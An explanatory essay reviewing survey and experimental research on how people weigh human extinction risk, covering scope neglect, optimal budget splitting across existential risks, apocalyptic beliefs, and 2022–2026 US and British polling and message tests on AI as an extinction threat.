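In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance means 2.4 billion. Spread over 100 years, that is 4 million expected deaths a year at 5% and 24 million at 30%. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so the median American in effect put preventing extinction first only when the expected yearly toll reached two fifths of current deaths.

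People may not multiply a threat's probability by the number of people it would kill, and Study 3 gives the clearest sign of this. Half the participants first considered a threat that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a threat to everyone on Earth. The highest possible answer for the city was 100%, which means one million expected deaths. Anyone who goes by expected deaths should therefore put extinction first at a chance of 1 in 8,000 or less, because a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing 8 billion people also means one million expected deaths. The median answer for extinction was 9.5%, at least 760 times that.

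This looks like scope neglect, although people who type percentages rarely type tiny ones, as the surveys of likelihood found.

The other reading is that people had reasons to pursue something other than minimising expected deaths. Poverty and illness are hurting people now, whereas extinction may never happen, and many people think a government's first duty is to citizens in need. The ranking gives this reading some support, because the only two of the eight items that concerned "reducing risks" came sixth and last, behind all the aims that would relieve a present hardship. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine how much weight people give to those alive today.

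A preference for people alive today can't fully explain this view, though, because the figure of 400 million expected deaths already excludes later generations. People who hold the view must also have another reason, such as the urgency of current suffering.

Multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of lives at stake isn't enough to choose between causes, because the choice also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. Suppose $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, saving 8,000 lives in expectation. If the same sum spent on malaria would save one life for every $5,000, it would save 200,000. Someone comparing expected lives saved would then choose malaria. They would choose preventing extinction only if the money lowered the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points, or if they also counted future generations.

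In Study 1a, 92% of respondents said humanity could act to reduce the risk at least slightly, and in Study 4 two thirds agreed that society could reduce it meaningfully this century. But the researchers didn't ask how large a reduction people expected, or at what cost.

### Arguments that didn't change priorities

The question about the city was meant to make the stakes of extinction more obvious, and it lowered the median chance that people required from 20% to 9.5%. Everyone then said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five present issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the present issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was only slightly higher among those who had considered the city (0.64) than among those who hadn't (0.54), and the difference could easily be chance (p = .25).

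In Study 4, half the participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate the chance of an event and the harm it would do, and to multiply the two. One exercise featured a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most of them learned the method (85% solved at least two of three practice problems), and the researchers then told them to use it. The trained group still required about the same chance of extinction as the untrained group (20% compared with 22%) and gave preventing it about the same priority (−0.69 compared with −0.68).

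The lesson did change participants' estimates of the chance of extinction, but in the wrong direction from the researchers' point of view. Trained participants put the chance at 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. As a result, 77% of trained participants required a higher chance than they thought existed, compared with 61% of untrained participants.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give a reason to doubt this. On the same scale and with the same five rival issues, the groups that received no intervention averaged +0.54 in Study 3, leaning towards preventing extinction, and −0.68 in Study 4, leaning away from it. The gap is about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by convention. The questions differed between the studies, and the samples may have too. In Study 3, people had just read about a risk that would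 certainly kill everyone if it happened, and had not yet been asked how likely they thought extinction was. In Study 4, they had to estimate the likelihood first. People's priorities may depend heavily on what they have just been thinking about, even if those priorities resist argument.

A low ranking isn't evidence that people fail to see how large extinction would be. Most of these respondents called extinction bad, thought it could be prevented and wanted more spent on preventing it. The question about the city made them more willing, in principle, to put prevention first, but they still ranked it no higher.

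### Dividing a budget between several risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to act as the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide between preventing three possible disasters, each of which would end humanity. Their analysis covers 2,072 people in two experiments.

Preventing extinction is unusual because humanity has to survive every one of the risks. If we have an 80% chance of surviving one risk and an independent 90% chance of surviving another, our chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Ordinary harms add up instead, so a city that prevents a fire has saved lives even if a flood comes later. But preventing a nuclear war brings no benefit if a pandemic then kills everyone.

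For two risks, the best way to divide the money takes only a few lines to work out. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a risk if we spend nothing on it, *a* the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and *v* the share of the budget that we spend on it. We want to make

(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂)

as large as possible, where *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 1. Taking *a*₁ and *a*₂ outside the brackets gives

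*a*₁*a*₂ × (*s*₁/*a*₁ + *v*₁) × (*s*₂/*a*₂ + *v*₂).

Elga and his co-authors call the ratio *s*/*a* a risk's "complacency", *c*. It is high when we are likely to survive anyway or when money hardly helps. However we divide the budget, the two brackets add up to *c*₁ + *c*₂ + 1. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal (5 × 5 is more than 4 × 6), so we should make the brackets equal, which means that

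*v*₁ = ½ + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/2.

If this is more than 1, the whole budget should go to the first risk, and if it is below 0, to the second.

The paper gives an example in which our chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, and the money could raise the first to 9% or the second to 80%. The first option more than doubles the chance it improves, while the second only doubles it. The second still looks far better because it adds 40 percentage points instead of five. If we can split the money and each share produces a proportional gain, then *c*₁ = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and *c*₂ = 0.40/0.40 = 1. The formula gives *v*₁ = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

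| How we spend the budget | Survive the first risk | Survive the second risk | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4% | 40% | 1.60% |
| All on the second risk | 4% | 80% | 3.20% |
| All on the first risk | 9% | 40% | 3.60% |
| Half on each | 6.5% | 60% | 3.90% |
| 60% on the first, 40% on the second | 7% | 56% | 3.92% |

An even split is almost as good as the best split here, but in other cases it does much worse. If we have a 10% chance of surviving one risk and an 80% chance of surviving another, and the budget would add 15 percentage points to either, the ratios are 0.67 and 5.33. The whole budget should then go to the first risk, which gives a 25% × 80% = 20% chance of surviving both. An even split gives about 15%.

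### What people got right and wrong

In the first experiment, 783 participants each divided the money in six tasks. They correctly gave more to risks that money would reduce more, but they spread it too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread with entropy, which is 0 when everything goes to one of the three risks and about 1.10 when each gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. If the participants' figure was calculated from the average allocation for each task, it may exaggerate how evenly individuals spread their money, because averaging people who each back a different risk gives a more even split than any of them chose.

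Participants' clearest mistake was giving too little weight to humanity's starting chance of surviving each risk. The researchers fitted a simple model with one weight for this starting chance and another for how much the money would help. Participants' weight for how much the money would help was about 80% of the weight that best reproduced the correct answers, but for the starting chance the figure was only 27%.

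Presenting the tasks better didn't improve people's performance in the second experiment. One version, shown to 797 people, described the same tasks in terms of survival instead of disaster. Another, shown to 492, also stated how many times the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk, which is the kind of comparison the problem calls for. The added figures seem to have confused people, as 59% of those who saw them failed a question checking that they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall chance of survival, so that nobody has to do the multiplication.

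These mistakes may not matter much in practice. The tasks included starting chances of survival as low as 1%, but the starting chance hardly matters when survival is likely. If we have a 95% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, adding a percentage point to the first raises overall survival by 0.99 points, and adding one to the second raises it by 0.95 points. The median American in the studies by Coleman and colleagues put the total risk at 5%, so by the public's own estimate, the starting chance that participants neglected makes little difference.

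Spreading money evenly also makes more sense outside the experiment than in it. The tasks assumed that the last million dollars spent on a risk does as much good as the first, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic. If the best projects are funded first and later ones do less good, there is more reason to put some money into each risk.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment with smaller risks and real money. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which meant losing their whole bonus and any chance to earn more. Every £0.02 they spent halved the risk in that round. Halving a 10% risk removes five percentage points, so it is worth £0.02 to anyone with more than £0.40 at stake, counting future earnings. Halving a 2.5% risk removes 1.25 points, so it is worth £0.02 only to someone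 with more than £1.60 at stake. People spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, so they went extinct more often than they needed to.

People in this game responded too weakly to the size of a probability. The loss was the same in every round at any given point in the game, just as all three disasters in the budget tasks would have ended humanity. Differences in the scale of the harm therefore can't explain how people divided their money in either experiment.

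### Who or what will end the world

People's ideas about how the world will end may matter more than any calculation. In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan describe six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans. The survey covered Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

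Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of respondents in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean extinction by "the end of the world", while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into something better. The figure therefore doesn't contradict the much lower estimates of extinction in other surveys. It also strengthens the suspicion that some of the people who told Randle and Eckersley in 2013 that humans would be "wiped out" had a religious apocalypse in mind.

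The researchers developed a questionnaire with five dimensions: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much personal control people have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They randomly assigned each person to read about one of five kinds of threat: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People rated how severe the threat was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. These actions were spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

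| People who believed more strongly that... | Response to the threat they read about |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Saw it as more severe, and supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause the end | Saw it as more severe |
| A divine force will cause the end | Supported extreme action less |
| They have some control over the end | Supported extreme action more |
| The end will be good | Tolerated more risk, but also supported extreme action more |

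The results in the table come from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, except the one for personal control, which comes from *Apocalypse now?* by the UCI School of Social Ecology. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, by UBC Psychology, Billet's former department, adds that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action.

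The beliefs predicted responses fairly well by the standards of such surveys. They accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the threats were and 16% in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). The severity figure partly reflects overlap between the beliefs and the ratings, because anyone who expects humans to destroy the world soon will call nuclear war a severe threat. The link between believing in divine causes and supporting action less is more informative, since neither view implies the other.

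The bottom row of the table puzzled the researchers because it links believing that the end of the world will be good with supporting drastic steps against its possible causes. Part of the explanation may be that these steps included overthrowing the social order. That is an odd remedy for a supply-chain crisis, but it may appeal to someone who expects a better world to follow the collapse of this one. The result held after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, though neither quite captures a wish to see the present order fall.

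All of these findings are correlations, and the one about religion may not hold everywhere. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* reports mixed evidence on how end-times beliefs relate to attitudes to climate change. It cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction.

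### Expecting the end and acting on it

The finding that people who think the end is near support more action conflicts with an argument from economics. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction can have less incentive to prevent it, because the risk makes them more impatient to enjoy things before the end comes. The risk of their own death has a weaker effect, because parents who may die young can still invest for their children, whereas extinction would kill the children too.

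Billet's respondents showed no sign of this on average. But they were stating an opinion, and the model is about what people give up. A respondent gives up nothing by saying in a questionnaire that they support a plan to spend 10% of GDP.

The result for divine causes looks more like what the 2011 forum post predicted, with people leaving a vast problem to a higher authority. But people in Shepherd and Kay's account stay passive because they trust the government, while someone who expects God to end the world may stay passive because they think nothing can stop it, even if they don't find the threat complex. Two people can agree that a nuclear war would kill billions and still disagree about preventing one, because only one of them thinks humans control the outcome.

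Control also matters to people with no religious beliefs about the end of the world. In Study 2, Coleman and colleagues asked how much different actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent). The average rating was 5.78 for governments, 4.87 for companies and 3.04 for typical individual citizens. People who think governments can do more than individuals have a reason to leave preventing extinction to the government, whether or not they trust it.

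People who rank preventing extinction below other aims may still be willing to read about it, but none of these studies measured that. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a research proposal on public responses to extinction and global catastrophes, includes a measure of whether people intend to look for information.

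## 2022 to 2026: AI as an extinction risk in polls and message tests

Most Americans now say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, but few name AI as a top issue. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Four months earlier, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters and found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

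Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name AI. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, a difference that rounding could explain. Expecting AI to end humanity apparently did little to make it a political priority for voters.

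The title of Jain's article goes too far in saying that these voters don't care. They could name only two issues, so someone who put AI third would look indifferent to it. The 6% who named AI may not have had extinction in mind, since AI also threatens jobs, and AI data centres have become an issue in several election campaigns.

Wording explains part of the gap between 73% and 27%. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and someone who puts the chance at 2% can honestly say they are concerned about this. Timing matters too, because Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of public warnings about AI agents escaping human control.

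Other polls from the same month gave similar results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) probably describe the same poll. The Express Tribune article reports that about two thirds saw a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow AI development than stop it.

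Those warnings came after The Argument's poll, and AI may have become more salient since. Other problems dominated earlier in the year. In February 2026, Gallup asked Americans an open question about the country's most important problem. *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that 29% named the government or poor leadership and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation.

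Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. This explanation is plausible for jobs, but it gives less reason to expect a similar change in opinion about extinction, because voters can't experience some of its effects beforehand.

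### Wanting the government to act without trusting it

The 2011 forum post suggested that people leave large, complicated problems to institutions they trust. Most Americans do want the government to deal with AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

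But most Americans don't expect the government to manage AI's risks. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. In March 2026, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Since most people lack trust in the government on this issue, such trust can't easily explain why AI ranks so low among the public's concerns.

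This doesn't refute Shepherd and Kay, whose claim was about differences between people. Those who find AI most confusing might trust the government more than others do, even if hardly anyone trusts it much. These polls can't be used to test that because none of them asked how complex people find AI.

The closest is another Quinnipiac question, on whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who chose the option of not knowing enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, while the share saying these people don't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The share saying they do stayed at 5%.

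So people who stopped saying they didn't know seem to have become critics rather than supporters. Shepherd and Kay would expect this, since they argue that confusion makes people trusting. But a year of bad news about AI companies could also have made people feel better informed and more hostile.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*. He felt helpless but found no comfort in the authorities. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He is only one man, but his resignation resembles what Fiske found about nuclear war.

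### Do people look it up?

No pollster appears to have asked whether people want to learn more about extinction from AI. The closest evidence comes from internet searches. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low during and after 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

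Low search figures are consistent with the 2011 idea, but they are weak evidence for it. Someone curious about the subject might type "is AI dangerous", watch a video or ask a chatbot, and people who never thought of searching weren't avoiding the subject. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" in August 2025 is more informative, because people looked it up when the news gave them a reason to, even though regulation hadn't become any simpler.

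Academic research does little to fill the gap. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. They were surprised to find almost no empirical research on attitudes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Most warnings about extinction concern AI at least that capable.

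### The 46% of April 2023

The first large polls already showed the gap between concern and salience. In early April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total.

Some readers objected that the survey had primed people to worry. It had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then about a proposed pause in AI research, quoting fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens, which began with extinction in general, listed AI among nine possible causes and left the question about the pause until the end. It asked people how concerned they were about a cause only if they didn't think it impossible. The total concerned about AI was again 46%.

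80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* called the figure surprisingly high and suggested that people who warn about AI might now need to worry less about sounding like science fiction. But respondents to this poll readily said they were concerned. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity.

YouGov found that 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race when it named no cause, but 66% were then concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear war should also be concerned about extinction, so naming a cause evidently produced some of the concern that the poll recorded.

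In the same month, Rethink Priorities (2023), the think tank where Elsey and Moss work, asked 2,444 US adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any specific threat, while 42% chose nuclear war. The two polls are compatible, since someone can worry about several threats but choose only one as the most likely.

Rethink Priorities also pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction could mean that they think it likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. It therefore asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about the harm AI might do, and 72% said only a little or not at all. It asked nothing comparable about crime or illness, so we can't tell whether this level of worry is unusually low.

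Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worrying about it than expecting extinction was. Lost jobs and other ordinary harms may be easier to imagine than extinction, and people may feel they can do more about them. If so, everyday worry depends more on how concrete a harm is than on how large the worst outcome could be.

Embarrassment may have kept some respondents from saying they thought extinction was likely. While 9% of people said extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, respondents guessed on average that 18% of Americans thought so. Some may have attributed their own belief to others because they didn't want to admit it. They may also have guessed badly, as people often do when they estimate public opinion.

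### Which threats people think of first

All nine threats in YouGov's poll would end humanity, so the number of deaths can't explain why some worry people more than others. Complexity could explain the difference, and if the forum post's explanation is right, asteroids should come to mind more readily than AI.

The table compares the American poll on concern with two British surveys. In the first, a 2023 YouGov poll, people chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. The second is Elsey and Moss's 2024 open-question survey of 1,452 people.

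| Threat | Concerned (US, 2023) | Chosen from a list (Britain, 2023) | Written down unprompted (Britain, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or war | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 29% | 37% |
| Climate change | 52% | 38% | 58% |
| AI | 46% | 17% | 9% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 37% | 20% | 25% |

More people were concerned about AI than about asteroids, but when people had to write down causes of extinction themselves, nearly three times as many named a cosmic event as named AI. The difference between countries probably doesn't explain this, because asteroids also ranked ahead of AI when Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the most likely cause. These results give the prediction some support.

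Climate change counts against the simplicity explanation, though. Its causes and remedies are about as complex as those of any threat on the list, yet British people mentioned it most. Familiarity fits both results better than simplicity. People hear about climate change constantly, and most know that an asteroid helped to kill the dinosaurs. In 2024, far fewer had heard a detailed argument that AI might kill everyone.

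Elsey and Moss found that men were more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons and less likely to mention climate change. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to mention AI most, which surprised the researchers because the party's manifesto hadn't raised it. They suspected this was an effect of the question, because Reform voters were less likely to mention climate change and so had a space to fill with another answer.

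### From 7% to 24%

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about extinction risk from AI, has asked Americans a similar open question four times. Respondents list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who listed AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

The latest survey had 300 respondents, so 24% is about 72 people, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. If the earlier samples were the same size, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 15% to 24% probably isn't, and the rise from 7% to 24% almost certainly isn't. All the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may know more about AI than the public does.

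The Observatory describes people as "aware" of the risk if they list AI. It counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Readers of its report objected that someone can know the arguments about AI and still think three other threats are more likely. The list also doesn't show how likely people think these threats are, because someone who considers extinction almost impossible can still name three.

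The organisation's own writer called the method rough, noted that some participants gave careless or contradictory answers, and trusted the trend more than the 24% figure. That seems right, since carelessness would have to increase sharply from one survey to the next to produce the rise.

The results measure a narrow kind of salience: whether AI comes to mind once people have been told to think about extinction. When The Argument asked voters what mattered to them, without mentioning extinction, AI reached only 6%. Many people have therefore learned to connect AI with extinction without thinking about extinction any more often.

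### Headlines, slogans and a public lecture

Three studies have tested how hearing about extinction from AI affects people. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the US and the UK to test whether such warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Some participants read headlines portraying AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present harms such as discrimination or misinformation, and others read about benefits.

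*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's summary of its own researchers' work, reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. A YouGov survey from early 2026 found a similar order of worries. While 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

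This result counts against a strict worry budget, in which fear of extinction would have to displace some other fear. It also counts against the claim that people turn away from problems because of their size, since participants who read about the largest harm became more concerned about it. But they had agreed to take part in a study that showed them the headlines, which they could have scrolled past in ordinary life.

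The experiments also can't show which feature of a threat makes it worrying. A headline about extinction and one about biased hiring software differ in scale, in how soon the harm would occur and in how likely readers are to experience it themselves. Hoes and Gilardi varied all three together, as their question required, and didn't set out to vary complexity.

#### Jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand regulation of AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

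Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random. The participant picked which message was the most compelling reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which was the least. Participants saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

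Of the six kinds of message, those about jobs did best and those about children came second. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than existential risk.

They suggest three reasons for the weak response to extinction: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and people engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own experience. The test can't separate these reasons, because the themes differed in scale, nearness, personal relevance and probably complexity.

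But the ranking counts against the first reason. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death on a vast scale, yet messages about them did moderately well. In the researchers' focus groups, people who talked about children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Death doesn't seem to put people off when they can picture it happening to someone like their own child.

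Personal relevance explains the order better. But although people in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, they rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore do better than others in a test and still not lead anyone to write to Congress.

The ranking is also relative, so a theme's last place doesn't mean that people would ignore its messages if they saw them alone. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad slogan can lower its average. The researchers report that a single message about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme. The test measured which message people found most persuasive, not which subject they wanted to learn about.

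The same article describes a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The low priority of AI is therefore not limited to the US or to the risk of extinction, which suggests that the extreme scale of extinction isn't the main cause.

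Trippenbach and colleagues address an obvious counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion on nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear destruction was not abstract to viewers, because they knew pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Their point about familiarity is reasonable, but according to Fiske's review, the film did not change views on arms control.

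#### An evening at Harvard

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries the kind of message that Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to dismiss. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the former Singularity Institute. On 11 March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes, then took questions for about 50 minutes, first from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then from the audience.

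In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and each median is the middle of one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. Those who knew least beforehand moved the most.

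| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.) The newcomers became more worried, and their confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If an hour of complicated argument had bewildered them, their confidence should have fallen.

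But the attendees were not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, they put the risk at about 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. People who find such subjects off-putting wouldn't have come to a Wednesday evening event about them, so the event can show what happens once people are willing to learn, but not why they become willing.

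The survey had no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Everyone heard the same talk, so the scale, complexity, nearness and personal relevance of the risk didn't vary. The only comparison was between people who already knew more about the risk and people who knew less.

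### Why awareness rose

The share of Americans in the Observatory's surveys who named AI more than tripled, although extinction didn't become a smaller problem and AI didn't become easier to understand. Scale and complexity may limit attention, but they can't explain this increase. The most likely causes are events, news coverage and people's own experience of AI.

Events are the explanation with the clearest support. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% by August 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the open letter calling for a pause followed in March 2023. Since August 2023 the figure has barely moved, and in June 2026 it was again 52%.

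Concern specifically about AI ending humanity fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov 2023). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again in June (YouGov 2025). The danger was just as large in March as in June, so these swings look more like a response to the news than to the size of the danger, though each poll has a margin of error of a few points.

Another test of this kind came in September 2026, when warnings from prominent people in the industry filled the news and polls soon afterwards found concern rising. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a rise in Britain too, using results from the week of the warnings. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear the warnings, but the Zurich experiments, in which headlines alone raised fear, make it more believable that the warnings had an effect.

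The warnings may also have made the danger seem nearer, and people became more concerned. We might have expected them to shut out a suddenly urgent and baffling threat, because Shepherd and Kay found that complexity was most clearly associated with avoidance when people thought a shortage was close. We can't tell from the increased concern whether people read any further, since someone can be alarmed by a headline and choose not to open the article.

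The evidence for familiarity is more mixed. Gallup (2026) found that people of all ages had become more familiar with AI and more negative about it. Among adults under 30, the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

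Age could account for much of that gap. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned (60% compared with 30%), and they probably also used AI more. Regular users were also more likely to expect AI to be good for society. In June 2025, 51% of people who used it at least weekly expected this, compared with 26% of all Americans. In the survey from early 2026, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else that technology would end humanity (43% compared with 41%). Using AI may make it easier for people to believe that a machine could become very powerful, without making them dislike AI.

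Politics complicates all these explanations, because liberals and conservatives diverged while living through the same three years of chatbots and warnings. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a separate poll that month in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

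Trust in the government might explain the difference. The president was a Democrat in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, and people may worry less about a danger when their own party is in charge. That would fit the step in Shepherd and Kay's chain in which trust makes people less inclined to look closely. The difference would also fit a simpler account in which voters follow their party's leaders. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that competing with China on AI is highly important.
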